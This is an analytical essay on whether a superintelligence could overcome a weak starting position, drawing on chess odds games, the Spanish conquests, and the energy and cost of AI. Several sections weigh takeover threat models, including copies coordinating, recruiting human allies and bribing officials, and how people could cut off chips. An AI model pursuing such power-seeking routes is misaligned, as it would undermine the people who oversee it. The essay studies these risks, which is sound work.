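The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts their results. A lead of *D* points gives odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1, so a lead of 200 gives about 3 to 1, 400 gives 10 to 1, and 800 gives 100 to 1. An International Master needs a rating of about 2400, and a grandmaster about 2500. The human record is 2882, and the chess program Stockfish is at about 3700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. The post argues that Stockfish beats people even though it doesn't understand every position better than they do.

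A stronger player can give "odds" by starting without a piece. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs odds-playing programs on home computers, thinks these values apply only near the end of a game. He estimates that starting without a knight is like being 3 pawns behind, without a rook about 4, and without a queen about 8 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025).

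In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), an amateur player asked how large a handicap the chess engine Stockfish would need for a person of ordinary ability to beat it. The amateur's estimated chance of winning an even game was 1 in 1.3 million. But Stockfish couldn't reliably win when it started without its queen, which seemed to show that a large enough advantage in resources defeats even a vastly better player.

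Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong program to test. It chooses moves as if its opponent will answer perfectly. Without a queen, every move loses to perfect answers, so Stockfish does little to favor the moves that people find hardest to handle. The developers of Leela, an open-source chess program, have since trained versions specifically for odds games against people, who play well but make mistakes.

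The special training made a large difference. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version of Leela by 7 points to 3 when it started without a knight. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, lost to a specialised version by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Either version would beat any human in an even game. The handicap a program can overcome therefore depends on both its general chess strength and how well it exploits its opponents' weaknesses.

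### How the results change with time and skill

The table gives results for the specialised versions. Each time limit is the time the human had for the whole game, plus the seconds added for every move.

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Leela's points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 | 44% |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 | 83% |
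| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 | 94% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 | 75% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 | 71% |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Players above 3000 on the site Lichess | Queen | 1 min | 363 of 446 | 81% |

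Benjamin won his match against Leela, while Caruana, who was second in the world and rated more than 300 points higher than Benjamin, scored half a point from nine games. Kaufman reported both results in an exchange with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The main difference was thinking time. Leela used about a second per move in the first three games against Benjamin and about a second and a half after that. Benjamin's two wins came in the first two games, so more computing might have helped Leela, though Kaufman accepts that this could be a coincidence. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Lenderman had an intermediate amount of time and lost by 14 wins to 2.

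The rook games give a rough estimate of how many rating points extra time is worth. For a game of 60 moves, players had two hours each in Jerusalem and about five minutes in the blitz games, a 24-fold difference. The Jerusalem players, with an average rating of 2166, did about as well as grandmasters with an average of 2714 did at blitz. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points, somewhat more than the usual estimate for even games.

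Organisers in Jerusalem offered prize money and ruled out cheating, and Leela played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. People won only five of the 31 games in which they started a rook ahead. The five winners all played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela's moves kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something. The winners usually simplified the game into an ending where the extra rook was decisive.

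A player with fewer pieces should generally avoid even exchanges. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that eight pieces against nine is a better ratio than four against five. Similarly, a weak newcomer in politics or war would do better to avoid open fights until it had grown.

Kaufman estimates that with long time limits, a player rated about 2400 would score half the points against Leela if Leela started without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would score half if Leela started without a knight. If this is right, a player rated 2800, like Caruana, would score about three quarters of the points at knight odds with the same time limits.

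Leela seems to overcome larger handicaps only when people have to play quickly. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to score more points than Leela over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games, with three minutes each plus one second per move, and only Xiong succeeded. Leela had performed over 100 rating points better before Kaufman allowed the extra second. When Leela gave up its queen for nothing, it still won most one-minute games against very strong players, but the best of them came out ahead when they had two minutes or an extra second per move.

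These handicaps are also small compared with the one a new superintelligence would face. By the piece values taught to beginners, a full set is worth 39 pawns, so Leela still has 87% of its opponent's material without a rook and 77% without a queen. A machine with no property and no army would be more like a player with a king and three pawns. The amateur who tested Stockfish thought it obvious that anyone could beat such a player.

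But a chess player with almost no pieces can't recruit the opponent's, whereas people with few resources often get what they want by recruiting others.

### What chess leaves out

Both chess players can see the whole board, a piece always goes where its player puts it, and defeat has no lasting consequences. The Leela programs had played more than a million odds games by December 2025, and their developers used the results to improve them. A machine that people would shut down after one failed attempt to gain power couldn't learn this way. Losing five games in 31 is an excellent result in chess, but a similar chance of failure would be a serious risk in a coup.

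In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that intelligence is only one source of power. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help, and a machine might have little of any of them. Grace also thinks people owe most of their power to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. Machines would probably absorb the knowledge easily, but how much they could do with it would depend on what people allowed. If a company sells a machine's work and keeps the money, the machine gains little power from being good at its job.

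The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace infers that we shouldn't expect a mind somewhat better than the best human to produce better weapons than a whole society can. This seems right for one mind working alone. Grace recognises that it doesn't apply to a large number of machines, and that the total amount of thinking they could do matters more than how clever each one is.

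Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can do better than a draw against a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as useful. The weather may be too chaotic for any mind to predict much further ahead than people can. Grace accepts that contests are different, because the benefit of being better lasts as long as the opponent is worse. A struggle for power is a contest, so this objection is weaker there.

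Differences in intelligence seem to matter little among people, perhaps because the human range is narrow. Grace doubts that it is. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while an amateur may be only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. But years of practice account for much of the difference between players, so chess is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence.

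Adam Elkus makes a related case in "AI Can't Beat Stupid", a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*. Elkus thinks stories of AI takeover treat intelligence as if it were already power, when someone has to turn it into power despite practical difficulties. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called such difficulties "friction". Reports turn out to be false, equipment breaks, and people don't do what the plan requires.

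Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a few advisers and relied on informants, spies and officers who each passed on what their superiors wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. American health officials knew far more than the public during the Covid-19 pandemic but still couldn't get many people to wear masks. Uber and Lyft drivers learned to coordinate to make the companies' software raise fares. If a machine tried to manipulate people, some of them would probably cheat it in return, with the help of their own machines.

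Elkus admits that none of this decisively rules out a takeover. The examples show that capable people and organisations often fail to get their way, but none of them could outthink their opponents as Leela can in chess. Leela also only needs to keep creating positions where mistakes are likely, without predicting which mistake an opponent will make. A machine might similarly approach a thousand officials without knowing which one would help. But unlike a chess player who avoids a trap, an official who refuses a bribe can alert others by calling the police.

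### Which limits copying and speed would weaken

A superintelligence that could copy itself would be less limited by having too few minds. Thousands of copies could work on different parts of a project, read every report that Putin's advisers would have summarised for him, and compare them for signs of lying. The copies could start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals, so they would coordinate more easily than people do. AI has recently solved famous open problems in mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work.

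Faster thinking helps less when a project includes other kinds of work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six for thinking and four for growing cells, treating patients and waiting for results. If machines cut the thinking to almost nothing, the drug still takes four years, so the project is only two and a half times as fast. Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments, but it can't make a patient recover sooner when the treatment takes a year.

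Physical work would limit machines until they had enough robots, and someone would have to build the first ones. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, so a hundred thousand copies of a physicist couldn't have replaced them. The copies would also need computers, which belong to people who can turn them off.

Consent is harder to assess. Copies could talk to millions of people at once and learn what persuades each of them. But a person who caught one copy lying would have good reason to distrust the others, a problem that human conspirators have to a lesser degree. Grace also points out that people mostly keep corporations under control, even though corporations seek power and pursue goals beyond any individual's abilities. This may be partly because corporations are made of people, who can refuse to go along with a plan. A machine that depended on human helpers would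 face the same difficulty, though it would only need the consent of enough people to defeat the rest.

### Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses this conquest and two others to argue that a small AI could take over the world.

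Cortés gained allies on the way to the capital among peoples who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city, and they took him hostage and tried to rule through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a rival state, while smallpox spread through the region.

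By the final attack in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking army. They had 16 cannons and 13 boats, while the Aztecs had 400 boats and between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. After the victory the Spaniards broke their treaties and came to dominate their allies too.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. He reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. According to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had about 40,000 men camped nearby and felt he had little to fear from a meeting. The Spaniards ambushed his attendants with guns and captured him. They collected a huge ransom in gold, executed him in 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. They then ruled through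 puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he had to retreat. The Spanish didn't fully control the region until 1572.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain these victories. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but local warriors could kill an armoured man, and powder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro, for example, could learn from what Cortés had done.

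The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes from the three cases that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even when its advantages are modest, it knows little about the place and its members quarrel seriously among themselves. An AI therefore might not need miraculous weapons. He imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the AIs end up in charge.

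Matthew Barnett and other readers replied that disease was the main cause. Smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and it probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war. In Mexico it killed the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma. Disease gave Europeans no such advantage in Africa, and they conquered most of it only in the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo answered that even a loss of 90% would not change the result much. If a small advantage lets a force defeat a region originally 10,000 times its size, the region is still 1,000 times its size after the epidemic, which he also found alarming. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or pass them on. Mexico's population did fall by something like 90% over the following century, but the first epidemic killed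 a much smaller share. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

Albuquerque's victories are the best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic. But he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés did, and he took ports rather than empires. The Portuguese gained very little in China or Japan.

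Many historians object to asking how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls the question misleading. One of those books, Stefan Rinke's history of the fall of Tenochtitlan, treats it as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against an old enemy. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war, since local allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

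The advantage from the weapons was also less lasting than older histories suggest. R. Alan Covey's book on Peru, which Dyck also reviews, describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

The historians are right that 500 men didn't defeat an empire of millions by themselves, so the conquests are better evidence that a small force may win with allies than that it can win alone. Each local ally had sensible reasons to join the Spaniards, and some were better off for a while. Companies, political parties or governments might have equally sensible reasons to rely on a powerful AI against their rivals. This weakens the argument from consent, because an AI could gain power with help from people who expected to benefit.

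It is still hard to explain why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. Kokotajlo mentions the Spaniards' diplomatic skill but thinks other things mattered more. One was probably that ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics killed the local population. The Neanderthals may have faced a similar problem, with newcomers arriving steadily from Africa. For an AI, the equivalent of these reinforcements would be new chips to run more copies, and people could cut off the supply more easily than the Aztecs could have stopped ships from leaving Spain.

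The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests can't show that intelligence brings power. The Spaniards had other advantages, such as better weapons, experience of conquest and immunity to a disease. A superintelligence might be able to produce better weapons and make up for its lack of experience by reading and planning. It wouldn't catch human diseases, and Barnett suggested that an AI that wanted to harm people might engineer new ones.

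People today also have more warning than the Incas did. The Incas knew little of what had happened in Mexico, and the Spaniards trapped Atahualpa in much the same way as Moctezuma. If experience was a large part of the Spaniards' advantage, people who had watched earlier conquests should have been much harder to deceive. Writers have discussed machines taking over since 1863, although such discussion is less useful than seeing an actual attempt.

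The Maya were harder to conquer than the Aztecs or Incas, even though the Spaniards had the same weapons and carried the same diseases. The Maya lived in many separate states, so capturing one ruler didn't give the Spaniards control of the rest, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

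## The energy and money that machine intelligence consumes

Every copy of a machine mind needs chips and electricity to run. If a superintelligence needed more of either than people could supply, it could never overcome its weak starting position.

### Stiefel and Coggan's forecast

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, forecast that energy would be a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to superintelligence on existing kinds of computer chip. They estimated the power it would need by multiplying four quantities:

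*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *E*(brain) | Power that a human brain uses | 12 watts |
| *f* | How many times more power a computer needs for the same thinking | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| *G* | Number of people the machine has to match | 8 billion |
| *s* | How far it has to exceed them, from the size of human brains relative to chimpanzee brains | 3 |

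The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's power output. If the machine only has to outdo one person, *G* is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of all US power stations in 2022.

Most of the lower estimate comes from *f*. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so simulating the roughly 100 billion in a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. They put this at 900 million times the power of a real brain, then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real neurons. But 2.7 gigawatts is only 225 million times the brain's 12 watts, so *f* should be a quarter of their figure.

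A bigger problem is Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that an intelligent machine must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a brain. They point out that pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it, but a computer that simulated every muscle fibre of the ox would use far more energy than the car. They accept that leaving out the biological detail might make a machine a thousand times more efficient. With that allowance and the corrected division, a machine three times as capable as one person would need about 240 gigawatts, which is a fifth of American generating capacity rather than 800 times that capacity.

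AI companies have since taken the approach that Stiefel and Coggan thought least promising, building language models that don't simulate the biology of neurons. In 2023 they wrote that building a footpath took more computational performance than any advanced AI had, and that few researchers were working on general intelligence. Three years later, AI models are solving famous problems in mathematics, and the largest AI data centres can draw about a gigawatt, roughly a millionth of the lower estimate. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the forecast could still be right, but the energy calculation is no longer a good reason to believe it.

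### Training a model once and running it every time

A company first pays to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it produces good output. It then pays to run the model each time someone sends a request, which engineers call inference.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes about 10²⁶ calculations, and answering one question takes about 10¹⁴. Training therefore takes about as many calculations as answering a trillion questions. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If each of them asked three questions a day, it would answer a trillion questions in about a year.

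Training is cheap when spread over that many answers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives training costs of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Even the larger sum comes to about a thirtieth of a cent per answer.

But companies soon replace their models, and they use many times as much computing for experiments and abandoned models as for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models. So the development cost per copy is trivial only if a model has very many users or stays in use for a long time.

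### Energy per request

The table gives estimates from *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published figures. The last column shows how long a 20-watt human brain could run on the same energy.

| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 | 6 hours |
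| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 7½ hours |

A coding agent is a model that works through a programming job by itself, calling on the model many times along the way.

The figure for the energy used by a short answer is fairly reliable. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text request to its Gemini assistant, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, found a median of 0.31. A widely quoted estimate from 2023 was about 3 watt-hours. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Google's figure falls to 0.10 if it includes only the active AI chips and leaves out cooling, idle machines and the rest of the server.

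The other figures are less certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind the figure for reasoning come from a single modelling study. Analysts inferred the figure for coding agents from their own usage, and Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives a range of 60 to 290 watt-hours.

An agent uses about as much energy as a programmer's brain would on a job that takes the programmer eight hours, and about 45 times as much on a job that takes ten minutes. Measured by finished work, *f* could therefore range from about 1 to a few dozen for this kind of task, rather than being in the trillions.

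More capable models tend to use more energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run. Switching on extended reasoning raised energy use about 3.7 times, and the improvement in results depended strongly on the model family. Energy use also depends on a model's design. Among models that scored above 80% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, the chips used from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

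### Data centres and the world's electricity

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much as 52 million human brains. Colossus 2 in Memphis is second, at 946 megawatts, although another Epoch AI page lists it at 1,246, which would make it the largest. These are estimates of capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of them to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

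Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for 1.7%. They drew about 55 gigawatts on average, roughly a third of the 160 gigawatts that 8 billion human brains use. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the total.

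Heavier use could quickly increase the power needed. Bahi's rule for scaling up is that a billion people who each use 24 watt-hours a day need an average of one gigawatt. If each of them gave a coding agent one task a day, they would need just over six gigawatts.

Electricity is a small part of the bill, however. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Operating costs would take about 42 years to equal the initial spending, and the chips will be obsolete long before then. Even if electricity prices doubled, the cost of an answer would not change much. Shortages of chips, memory and grid connections are more likely to limit AI in the next few years.

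### The attack on HAWK

Averages don't show what intelligence at the top of the range costs. Two results from 2026 come with enough detail to estimate a price.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in an American government competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The symmetry speeds up attacks so much that it effectively halves the length of the key. For the smallest version, the expected work to find the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break.

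The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

Suppose that an expert cryptographer costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. This is an assumption, and real costs vary a lot. A team of five would then cost:

- 5 × $250,000 ÷ 12 = about $104,000 for one month
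- 5 × $250,000 ÷ 2 = $625,000 for six months
- 5 × $250,000 × 2 = $2.5 million for two years

The machine was therefore cheaper if the team would have needed more than about a month. The team probably would have, since two years of review had missed the weakness, but the reviewers had other schemes to examine and weren't working on HAWK full time. The machine cost about $1,670 an hour, as much as 13 experts at $125 each, so it was good value only because it finished so soon.

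The comparison leaves out the researcher's week, which adds about $5,000 at the assumed salary. The $100,000 also excludes whatever Anthropic spent on problems where the model found nothing. Checking can also be expensive. The HAWK attack was easy to check because it runs as a program. For about the same cost, the same model also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the AES attack was correct, which would add about $42,000.

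The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. An expert could presumably have found it with enough time and patience. The result is still valuable, but it suggests that the model's advantage here came partly from trying many ideas quickly.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

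The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, working as one group, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to turn it into a form a computer could check.

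The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem and about 300 billion on all the problems they tried. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose cost is unknown, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

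If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, as many as 440 people work in a year. Each hour would have cost about $7.40. But an agent's hour isn't worth a mathematician's, because many agents must have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that led nowhere. There is also no sensible way to estimate what mathematicians would have cost instead, since nobody knows how many more years they would have needed.

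The energy use was modest. A short chat answer uses roughly a thousandth of a watt-hour per token. At that rate, 130 billion tokens take 130 megawatt-hours, which the New Carlisle data centre could supply in about eight minutes. A more capable model processing long texts probably uses much more, but the data centre could supply even ten times as much in about an hour and a quarter.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

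These prices will probably fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running models to reach a given score on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. If the price of the HAWK attack fell at the same rate, it would be between $1,000 and $4,000 after two years.

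Better software accounts for about a threefold fall each year, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Some newer models use only a fraction of their adjustable numbers for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and train models to reach an answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to get about 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's.

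Energy use has fallen too. *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions* reports that the median Gemini request used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier.

Earlier estimates of the fall in price were even larger. Epoch AI once found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. That estimate used the price per token, so it didn't account for newer models often producing many more tokens per answer. The current figure may also be too high, because small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in real work. Models below a certain size probably can't do difficult jobs at all, however well their developers train them.

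### Why total spending has risen all the same

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*. Its yearly rate of spending rose about 90-fold. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The obvious explanation is the Jevons paradox, in which lower prices lead to higher total spending. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. When the price falls, total spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated from records of AI use that it is just above 1 in the short run. If it is 1.1, halving the price raises use by a factor of 2.14 and spending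 by only 7%.

The elasticity was 2 in the earlier square-root example, and would be 1 with logarithmic returns, as in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". The estimate is closer to 1, which supports the objection from cost. But it covers only the short run, before companies have time to reorganise their work around cheaper AI, and it measures demand for more tokens rather than better ones.

Better models seem to explain more of the growth. They can do jobs that no amount of output from an older model could do, so the benefit rises at every level of spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as it became cheaper to match the abilities of older models. Du similarly found that the cheapest good models cost about 1/600 as much per token in early 2025 as GPT-3 did in 2020, while the prices of the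 most capable models did not fall steadily.

People have also moved to more demanding uses, and a task for a coding agent takes hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and has about 20 times as many now. Most of them don't need the best model for most questions, so spending also depends on which models buyers choose.

### How far chips are from the physical limits

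In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts and can do roughly 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. Each calculation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But a single calculation erases at least hundreds of bits, so the chip probably uses closer to a million times the minimum.

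Ordinary chips will run into other limits before they reach Landauer's minimum, because they also lose energy in their wires and through leaking current. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips of the usual design could become about 200 times more efficient. Computers that never erase information could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but Stiefel and Coggan doubt that they could work fast enough to be useful.

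These limits don't apply to the number of calculations a task needs, which better software keeps reducing. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thinking at that power. Stiefel and Coggan agree that superintelligence is possible in principle, and suggest that engineers might achieve it by copying how brains compute. Intelligence will always use some energy, but physics gives little reason to think that a superintelligence would be unaffordable.

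### What the owners get for the money

A guppy with a larger brain has fewer young, so its line dwindles unless the brain helps it survive or find mates. High costs don't put an AI model at a disadvantage as long as its owners keep paying them, which they do because they expect a return.

So far, revenue from machine intelligence has grown faster than the cost of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing cost about 150% of its revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was 55%, with $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses against $16.3 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two percentages come from different kinds of source and may not count exactly the same things, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it. *An update on AI's most important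 number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in the 12 months to August 2026, to over $40 billion.

Owners can also pay for intelligence long before it earns anything, whereas a fish gets no extra food now for young it might have in three years. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports a $518 billion computing bill, almost all of which must be future spending, given what the company has spent so far.

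Because AI companies are spending ahead of revenue, they depend on what investors believe. The IEA notes that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to fund from their own resources, so growth will depend on expected returns. If investors came to expect lower returns, companies might have to stop building larger models even if the technology still worked.

The return on an expensive AI system can be indirect. The Navier–Stokes problem carries a prize of $1 million, probably much less than OpenAI spent on solving it, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. It presented the proof as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving, which could be worth far more than the prize to a company that sells AI. The objection that nobody will pay for a superintelligence therefore requires evidence that its owners would get too little in return, and a high price alone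 doesn't establish that.

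## Which AI models buyers choose: the cleverest or the cheapest that will do

An AI company recovers the cost of a more intelligent model only if customers will pay for the extra ability. Most large AI companies sell several models at different prices, and customers can switch between them in minutes, so customers' choices are good evidence of how much they value more intelligence.

### One company's price list

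AI companies charge for the text a model reads (input tokens) and the text it writes (output tokens). The table gives Anthropic's prices per million tokens in late 2026. The Fable and Opus prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Opus 5.5*. The Haiku prices come from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), written when the model came out.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
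| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Reading a 10,000-token report and writing a 1,000-token summary costs 12 cents with Fable, 6 cents with Opus and about a seventh of a cent with Haiku. Haiku's lowest price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which made up about 90% of earlier requests, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026).

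Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5, which comes between Opus and Haiku, in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens. It planned to raise the price to $3 in September, but cancelled the increase three weeks before it was due. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the same pattern at three companies, with prices falling for lower and middle-level models while prices for the most capable models hold steady or fall more slowly. Haiku's price for short prompts fell by 90% in a year, to the same price OpenAI charges for its small model GPT-6 Luna. Fable's fell by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

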